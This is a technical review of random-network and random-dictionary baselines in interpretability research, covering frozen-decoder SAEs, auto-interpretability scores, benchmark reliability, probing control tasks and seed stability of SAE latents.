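An explained variance of 0.43 sounds respectable for a dictionary of random vectors, but a short calculation shows that it requires almost no learning. Take any activation and 73,728 random unit vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The 160 vectors that point most nearly toward the activation have squared cosines with it that average about 0.0043, which adds up to $s\approx0.69$. Now add these vectors, each in proportion to its cosine. Their components along the activation accumulate, while the other components point in unrelated directions and add up much more slowly. With the best overall scale, the sum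 explains

$$\frac{s}{1+s}\approx0.41$$

of the activation's squared length. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.30.

The frozen decoders with an even start explained between 0.40 and 0.46 of the variance on Gemma and between 0.27 and 0.29 on Llama, about as much as an untrained dictionary whose encoder is a scaled copy of its decoder. That untrained dictionary is the right null baseline for explained variance in these experiments. The fully trained SAE's 0.85 is about twice as high. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.785 is also far above the baseline, so the small movements that the constraint allows must improve reconstruction substantially.

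An ablation tested tighter limits. The first and last rows below come from the main experiment, and the second column gives the largest cosine a latent could reach with a direction perpendicular to its start.

| Minimum cosine with start | Cosine available for a new direction | Explained variance | Top-1 probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen, even start) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
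| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 greatly reduces explained variance but only slightly reduces probing and editing performance. They conclude that the downstream scores are too insensitive to confirm meaningful learning. Compared with fully freezing the decoder, letting each vector turn by at most 18 degrees closes 62 percent of the gap in explained variance and 75 percent of the gap in causal editing, but doesn't improve top-1 probing. This suggests that a dictionary can stay very close to its random start and still get most of its advantage over a random dictionary in reconstruction and editing from training.

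The paper's argument that so little movement can't produce meaningful alignment rests on the bound of about $10^{-316}$, which makes exact matches very unlikely but still allows partial matches of 0.6. The paper doesn't compare the soft-frozen vectors with those of the fully trained SAE, so it doesn't show which new directions the soft-frozen vectors turned toward.

### Do ordinary SAEs train lazily?

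The soft-frozen decoder forces an SAE's decoder vectors to stay close to their initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues chose this constraint because ordinary SAEs also seemed to stay near their starts. They tracked the training of a JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent learns its own firing threshold. Its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training and 0.82 after 10 percent, and ended at 0.86. Histograms at 5 and 10 percent showed that most decoder vectors were still close to their initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore hypothesized that SAEs train lazily, reducing reconstruction error mainly through tiny adjustments to random vectors.

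The early closeness is interesting because a decoder vector with a consistent gradient could have moved a long way in the first 5 percent of training, which is about 6,100 steps. At the learning rate used, the AdamW optimizer can change each entry of a vector by about 0.0002 per step, and a typical entry of a unit vector in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02.

But the evidence covers only the first tenth of training. The histogram caption states that decoder vectors stay near their initialization "throughout training", yet the paper reports no cosines from the end. The paper is also inconsistent about where the histogram at 10 percent of training peaks. The text puts the peak near 0.8, a turn of about 37 degrees, and the caption puts it near 1.0, almost no turn.

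The soft-frozen experiment gives indirect evidence about the end of training. The ordinary and soft-frozen SAEs had the same initial weights and saw the same data in the same order. Apart from small numerical differences, the two runs should stay identical until some vector in the ordinary SAE crosses the 0.8 limit. The ordinary SAE explained significantly more variance in all six comparisons, so at least some vectors crossed the limit, and crossing it improved reconstruction. We can't tell from the scores how many vectors crossed or how far they went.

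Decoder cosines don't settle whether training is lazy, because they don't show how far the encoder has moved or whether the whole SAE still behaves like its linear approximation at initialization. The revised version of the paper is more cautious about the mechanism. It suggests that the encoder mainly learns to select from an expressive random dictionary, but calls this a hypothesis that the experiments have not confirmed.

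### Auto-interpretability scores the encoder

The auto-interpretability result is the most striking, because a mean of 0.88 is almost as good as 0.90, but it is also the easiest to misread. The score measures how well a description predicts *when* a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines train their encoders without restriction.

Suppose a latent's decoder vector is random and frozen. Training can still turn its encoder vector into a reliable detector of future dates. A language model would describe this latent correctly and predict well when it fires, so the latent would get a high interpretability score even if the decoder vector it adds to the reconstruction has nothing to do with dates. The score would be evidence that the encoder learned something, but wouldn't show whether the decoder vector means anything.

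The frozen encoder is the better control for the auto-interpretability score, because the score measures the encoder and a frozen encoder can't learn. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, far fewer than with trained encoders. A random start is therefore not enough for the encoder to match trained ones on auto-interpretability.

Still, 30 percent is a lot for random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues also found coherent themes in the texts that activate the highest-scoring baseline latents, such as measurements and kind descriptions of people. One likely reason is that the activations come from a trained language model, which already places related texts near one another, so even a random direction with a high threshold may select related texts. The input text can contribute structure too, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*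 (2025) found similar scores for SAEs on trained networks and on networks with random weights.

In a related experiment on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. In layers 3 and 9, some trained latents responded to more clearly coherent sets of images than random ones did. In layers 5 and 7, many trained latents were ambiguous and not always clearly different from random ones.

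### Single latents and groups of latents

Another objection is that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of latents, even if no single latent captures it. Top-1 probing would then miss much of what training achieved.

Korznikov and colleagues give two answers. The first is that researchers label, steer and intervene on individual latents, and these uses lose much of their justification if only groups of latents have meaning. This is a fair point about how people use SAEs, but it doesn't show that the dictionary as a whole is no better than a random one.

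Their second answer is that the best frozen baseline falls only 3.0 to 7.9 percent short of the trained SAE in top-5 probing. In five of the six settings, the shortfall is larger with five latents than with one. For JumpReLU at layer 12, it grows from 0.2 to 6.2 percent. This would be expected if trained latents work better in groups, as they suggest in the caption to their top-5 plot. Five latents are also few compared with the 160 that are active at once. Reconstruction uses all 160, and the trained SAE reconstructed better in every comparison.

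### Recovering known features

Because nobody knows the correct dictionary for real activations, Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and counted a direction as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, they explained 71 percent. BatchTopK recovered 297 directions (9 percent) and JumpReLU 225 (7 percent), nearly all of them among the most common.

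These results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary, but they don't measure how close the learned dictionary is to its random start. A decoder vector can move far from its initial value and still end up pointing in the wrong direction.

The first version of the task may also be too hard for any method. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions are needed to identify the active features when the true dictionary is known. The threshold was about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions for $k$ active features out of $m$. For 20 out of 3,200, that is about 203, twice what the synthetic activations had. Their estimate comes from smaller dictionaries, so it is only a rough guide here.

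In the revised paper, plain TopK SAEs are an exception to the poor recovery. On a separate synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for three other types at the same sparsity. But on real activations, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen baselines.

### Are the benchmarks good enough?

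In their February 2026 abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, published with the conference version, they conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". They also limit the claim about poor recovery on synthetic data to three of four SAE types. The headline scores did not change.

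The second conclusion fits the evidence much better, since a tie may only mean that the score is too lenient. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) investigated that possibility for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests and the source of the probing and editing scores above.

He first evaluated one fixed SAE five times with different seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single evaluations must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. This threshold was 0.035 for top-1 probing, 0.012 for top-5 probing, 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.004 for the combined causal-editing score. The top-1 gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the best frozen decoder would be within the noise of single evaluations, but the top-5 gap of 0.052 would exceed it. These thresholds don't include the variation from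 retraining the SAE.

Retraining with a different seed adds a lot of variation to an SAE's scores. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and scored them throughout training. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On top-1 probing, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a researcher trained each variant only once, the differences in their scores would mostly reflect the seed.

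He then scored 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Sparse probing tracked dictionary quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that the SAEs could represent. But when the probe could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between their decoder vectors and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so mediocre and good dictionaries can get nearly the same high score.

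Two other SAEBench tests did worse. Both measure what happens to a probe when the evaluator switches off selected latents. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. One test also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues did not use these tests, so their results don't depend on them. But Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or causal editing against known features, because auto-interpretability needs real text and causal editing needs a real language model.

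The most reliable test in the audit was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues used the older form, which has five, so their frozen baselines would be more informative on the larger set. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and interpret the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

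### Latents that never leave their start

In some SAEs, one can trace exactly how the random initialization determines whether a latent dies. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical SAEs on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a language model, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

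The cause was a large average activation. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $w_i$ the initial encoder vector of latent $i$. With the biases at zero, the latent's input before ReLU is

$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a latent's small random encoder weight on that entry then determines whether the latent fires on every input or on none, because a weight of 0.01 adds about 10 and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10.

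The severity depends on $\gamma$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon, Adams and Zou derive the share of latents that ReLU keeps permanently at zero:

$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. For $\gamma=1$, only about one latent in 100,000 is dead. For $\gamma=15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formula gives 39 percent. In a TopK SAE, many more latents are dead because the same few win the competition on every input. With 64 active out of 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula gives 98 percent, which is also the share that they measured on AlphaFold3 before training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two kinds of death.

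In synthetic tests with $\gamma=20$, latents that were dead only because they ranked below the top K revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the top K shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations could revive only if the SAE's bias learned to subtract the mean, which took much longer. When Simon, Adams and Zou froze the bias, these latents never revived. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million steps.

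Setting the initial bias to the center of the activations reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. Centering also improved the trained dictionary on ESM3, a protein model, where a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts and an ordinary one with 8,192 captured 73. These results are clear evidence that the dictionary depends on its initialization, although they concern the bias more than any particular random draw. Centering was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 directions held 99 percent of the variance.

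Permanently dead latents keep their initial vectors, so they can also inflate measurements of closeness. If 72 percent of latents were dead throughout training and every other latent had become perpendicular to its initial vector, the average cosine would still be 0.72. Dead latents can't explain the early closeness on Gemma, because Korznikov and colleagues found that only 0.1 percent of latents were dead in the fully trained SAE.

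### Starting from another dictionary

A better start can also save time without changing the outcome. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a classical dictionary-learning method that alternates between finding the best sparse code for each activation with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary. They started it from either random directions or a trained SAE's decoder, and measured how well the resulting codes correlated with the true ones on new combinations of features.

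With 100 features, starting from a TopK SAE's decoder gave an initial correlation of 0.87, which rose to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. A random start began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to catch up. Starting from the decoder of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE saved about 20 to 50 rounds. The final correlation was the same from either start, and both sets of codes closely matched the true ones, so they must also have closely matched each other. Starting from an SAE decoder therefore sped up learning but had little effect on the final dictionary.

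With 5,000 or more features, the initial advantage disappeared and neither start led to a good dictionary. Equal scores are much weaker evidence here, because two dictionaries can be equally far from the truth without resembling each other.

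## Controls that use untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the dictionary and kept the trained language model, but a researcher can also randomize the network instead. The researcher gives the same architecture random weights, runs the same texts through it, and trains an ordinary SAE or probe on its activations. If the result is as good as on the trained network, it can't be due to what the network learned. It must come from something the two networks share, which could be the input text, the architecture or the method itself.

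A control that uses an untrained network tests whether random network weights are enough to produce the artifact. It doesn't measure how far the network's weights moved in training, and the random weights are usually newly sampled rather than the ones the network started from.

The control became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its gradient with respect to the input is $(w_1,w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation changes whenever the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained classifiers all at once, cumulatively across layers, or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable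 AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights.

The outcome of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. A photograph of a single object may give every method the same outline to find, and a failure would then reflect the photograph as much as the method.

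### SAEs on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared in 2025 and then at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies the control to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs at many layers of each model, on 100 million tokens of text, with 32 latents active per token. They compared five versions of each model:

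- the trained model;
- "step 0", the weights from which Pythia's own training began;
- a re-randomized model, in which every weight matrix is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "papers" never looks the same twice.

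They computed auto-interpretability scores for 100 latents per SAE. In their version of the test, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges from a description of the latent whether it fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage higher than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near 0.5. On the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The random versions' explained variance was also much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. These findings held for SAEs trained on a billion tokens and for dictionaries of different sizes.

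The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than the step 0 model did, especially in how strongly their latents fired. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights change in size during training, and re-randomizing preserves the trained sizes. A gap between a trained network and its own initialization could therefore partly reflect the size of the weights rather than learned content.

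Another of their checks suggests that the auto-interpretability score is insensitive in general. On Pythia-1B, they trained a much smaller SAE with only four active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations far worse than the full-sized SAEs did, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar.

One measure did separate the trained and random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

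$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low, so most latents fired on one or a few tokens even in late layers.

The difference is clearest for individual latents. In the random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description predicted its firing. But the trained model had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, so it seems that only the trained model grouped different words by meaning.

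The sampled latents are consistent with this. At step 0, one latent fired on "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "Fest". A latent from a re-randomized model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic description referred to people or entities with authority over something and missed the obvious pattern.

### Why random networks have readable latents

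A random network can pass on sparse structure that was already in its input. Suppose an input vector has the form $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are directions, $z$ is a code with few nonzero entries and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions but not the code $z$, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ can learn the columns of $WD$ and recover much the same code.

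In a language model, the code could simply be which token is present. Every occurrence of "papers" starts with the same embedding, even if that embedding is random, and a transformer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. This is enough for a latent to detect "papers". It also explains why the noise control fails, since that control contains no information that two occurrences of "papers" are the same word.

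Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs could represent the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer ReLU network. They infer that the outputs of such networks are fairly sparse regardless of the input. They saw a similar effect with real word vectors, but used only one seed.

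The study does not establish which mechanism matters more in transformers. The poor reconstruction in the noise control suggests that consistent tokens matter a lot, but that control used trained weights. The study did not include a control with both random weights and noise embeddings, which would show how much sparse structure a random transformer creates by itself.

### How much the scoring explains

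A common objection is that the scoring pipeline produces the tie between random and trained networks. A latent that fires only on "papers" is about the easiest kind to describe and check, because the language model only has to look for that word. A random network with many single-word latents can therefore score as well as a trained network whose latents are more interesting but harder to describe.

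The entropy results support this explanation, and Heap and colleagues give largely the same one. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones. The objection weakens the case against SAEs but strengthens the case against the score, because a high average score is poor evidence that the latents reflect what the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high scores for SAE latents on a random GPT-2, even though those latents did not reappear when they changed the SAE's seed.

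Other measures separate trained from random networks quite well. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure in chess games from trained transformers than from random ones. Unlike a word in a text, a useful chess concept such as a fork does not correspond to a single input token, so a random network passes less of this structure from its input to the SAE.

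*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), an example from language models, looks for meaningful features directly in small sets of activation dimensions, without training a dictionary. The scores below measure how well those dimensions detect a feature, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights | Candidates scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
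| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random networks still did better than guessing, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that remain after the random layers. The right baseline for Mistral is therefore about 0.68 rather than 0.5, which cuts its margin over the baseline by about half. Each comparison used a single random seed.

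### Random encoders and the number of labels

Researchers who study probes have known about strong random baselines for longer. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word. The probes predicted either each word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels for its grammatical role. Zhang and Bowman varied how many labelled sentences the probe could use. The table shows accuracy in percent for the better of each network's two recurrent layers. The baseline always chooses a word's most frequent tag.

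| Probe's training data | Part of speech: baseline | Untrained | Trained | Supertags: baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network is only 3.2 points behind the trained one when the probe is trained on all the labels, but 20.3 points behind, and worse than the simple baseline, when it is trained on 1 percent of them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data could memorize combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones.

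The same two networks can look nearly equal or very different depending on how many labels the probe gets. The word-identity result shows that a random network can beat a trained one because training discards information, so a negative gap doesn't mean that training achieved nothing.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random networks to turn sentences into vectors, then used the vectors for ten standard tasks, such as judging sentiment. On average, InferSent, which had learned from labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below it. SkipThought did better than the random encoder on five tasks, by up to 3.1 points, and worse on the other five, by up to 5.5. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SkipThought, which used older word vectors.

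The random encoders in that study still used pretrained word vectors, so the result shows that training the part that combines words added little, not that the tasks needed no learning. Using a random matrix to expand the word vectors from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5 to 88.8 percent, so a fair random control needs as many dimensions as the trained representation.

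### Random labels test the probe

A different control keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag. If "dog" got the verb tag, it kept that tag in every training and test sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-tag task.

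On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher score on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any tags. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

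Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained network, which passed ELMo's trained word vectors through random recurrent layers. These are the results for linear probes on parts of speech:

| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate on real tags than a probe on an untrained network. But it is much worse at memorizing random tags, so words are harder to identify from this layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must rely on something else that ELMo learned about parts of speech. Their conclusion is too strong, since 65.2 percent accuracy on random tags still requires recognizing many words, but the two probes probably do use different information to reach similar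 accuracy on real tags.

The two controls can also give conflicting results in the other direction. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.5 percent on ELMo's first layer and 86.5 percent on the untrained network, so ELMo's learned weights clearly improved the score. But the same probe scored a point higher on a version of the task with random labels, which tests how much the probe can learn by itself. Its accuracy on ELMo could therefore owe a lot to memorization.

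*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the design of these random tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word one fixed tag. The best solution is therefore pure memorization, so the control task is a strange comparison for a language task.

Researchers have since adapted the controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce a correct answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of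 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### An untrained network that decodes chemistry

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studies SynFlowNet, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. A GFlowNet learns to produce varied outputs with high rewards, and the reward in this study was a standard measure of drug-likeness.

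Linear probes were trained to predict eleven chemical properties from SynFlowNet's internal vectors for 32,054 molecules. They scored 0.996 for size and a perfect 1.000 for the presence of halogens such as chlorine. When the same architecture had random weights, every score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, the property SynFlowNet was trained on, the probe explained 0.581 of the variation with random weights and 0.586 with trained ones.

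This happens because the network's input describes the molecule's atoms and bonds, which fully determine all eleven properties. Random layers preserve enough of this description for a linear probe to use. A probe on basic counts and structural patterns from chemistry software, with no neural network, did slightly better on drug-likeness, at 0.612.

A random-label control did not detect the problem. With shuffled labels, the classification probes fell to chance, which A S and colleagues take as evidence that the real scores do not come from memorization. But shuffling labels molecule by molecule is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a probe that memorizes the random tag for "dog" can reuse it on the next "dog". A label memorized for one molecule does not help with another, so even a probe that memorized every label would score at chance on new molecules.

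They also tested the probes on molecules with core structures absent from the training data. The chemistry-software baseline fell to 0.568, which put the trained network ahead by 0.019. They argue that this lead can't safely be taken as evidence of learned chemistry, because the untrained network nearly tied the trained one on the original split. They did not run the untrained network on this harder split.

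Training certainly changed SynFlowNet's behavior, because an untrained network can't reliably build molecules with high rewards, but these probes don't measure that ability. The study used only one random initialization, which is probably enough to show that a difference of 0.005 is unimportant but not to estimate how much random networks vary. A S and colleagues also found SAE latents for individual halogens in the trained network, but they have not trained an SAE on the untrained one, so those latents can't yet be attributed to training either.

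### A dead salmon and a significance test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a warning like the dead salmon study in neuroscience, because probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. In that 2009 study, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and some regions appeared to respond. They had tested so many small regions that some appeared to respond by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this.

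Its remedy is to treat random networks as a null hypothesis. A researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random ones, and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks reaches the observed score, $p$ is about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, $p$ would still be below the usual 0.05 threshold.

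The paper tests three probing results with 100 random networks each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The sentiment probes used the average activation over all the words in a review, and a random network's average may still reveal whether a word like "awful" was present. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the later layers were moving ahead of the random networks and the test used only 1,000 sentences.

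The third test probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random networks kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 0.45 of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and finished far above the random range. Pythia learned some geography, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings too would have shown that the information came from training, but not where in the model it was.

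A dead-salmon result can survive a test against fully random networks, although the paper claims that none can. At the 5 percent level, about one random network in twenty still passes, and testing all twelve layers of BERT separately gives each network more chances. If the layers were independent, 46 percent of random networks would pass in at least one layer. The original salmon problem therefore returns unless the researcher corrects for the number of layers.

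Some of the other null models that the paper suggests suit only certain claims. For example, randomly rotating the activations is a useful null for claims about individual neurons but not for linear probes, because a ridge probe can rotate its weights to match and get exactly the same score.

### What a tie leaves open

If a trained and an untrained network get the same score, that score isn't evidence of learning. Showing that the two networks represent the property in the same way would take further evidence.

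Suppose a probe predicts whether a review that contains "not" and "good" is negative. In a random network, the probe may read off the two words separately and learn from its labels how they combine. A trained network may already have combined them into a direction for negative opinions, which its later layers use. With enough labels, both probes could score 95 percent. Using fewer labels might reveal the difference, as it did for Zhang and Bowman. Another possible test is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the trained network's output changes. This second test isn't useful on a random network, because its output is meaningless with or without the change.

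A gap between the scores of trained and untrained networks shows that the trained weights matter to the score, but not why. They may matter because of their scale, because they discard distracting information, or because they represent the property in question. Giving each untrained weight matrix the same variance as its trained counterpart, as Heap and colleagues did, controls for scale, and re-randomizing one block at a time can help locate the effect.

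## Dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds

Training an SAE takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with different initial vectors, keeping the network and training data fixed, and count how many latents reappear. This tests the effect of the SAE's initialization, but not the network's.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each. Under their strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, two runs shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. A blog post on the project by their research group, EleutherAI, reports 53 percent for what looks like the same Pythia setup and rule. Neither text explains the difference, so a ten-point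 gap between two studies may not mean much.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1 percent ($0.58^8$) would have no counterpart. Latents must therefore differ a lot in how likely they are to reappear. The share without a counterpart seemed to level off above zero as they added runs, but nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

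Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing with 86.5 percent accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably never have seen this latent.

### Ninety-six dictionaries on GPT-2

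Gerasimov and colleagues studied individual latents on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Every run used a billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They took one run as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other runs with a decoder vector at cosine}\ge 0.7\text{ to latent } i}{95}.$$

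On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. About half were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which a latent fires, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
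| Descriptions containing the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions containing the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Typical unstable latents fired on words that begin with "Tro" or "Div", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases like "so as to". GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable from their written descriptions alone.

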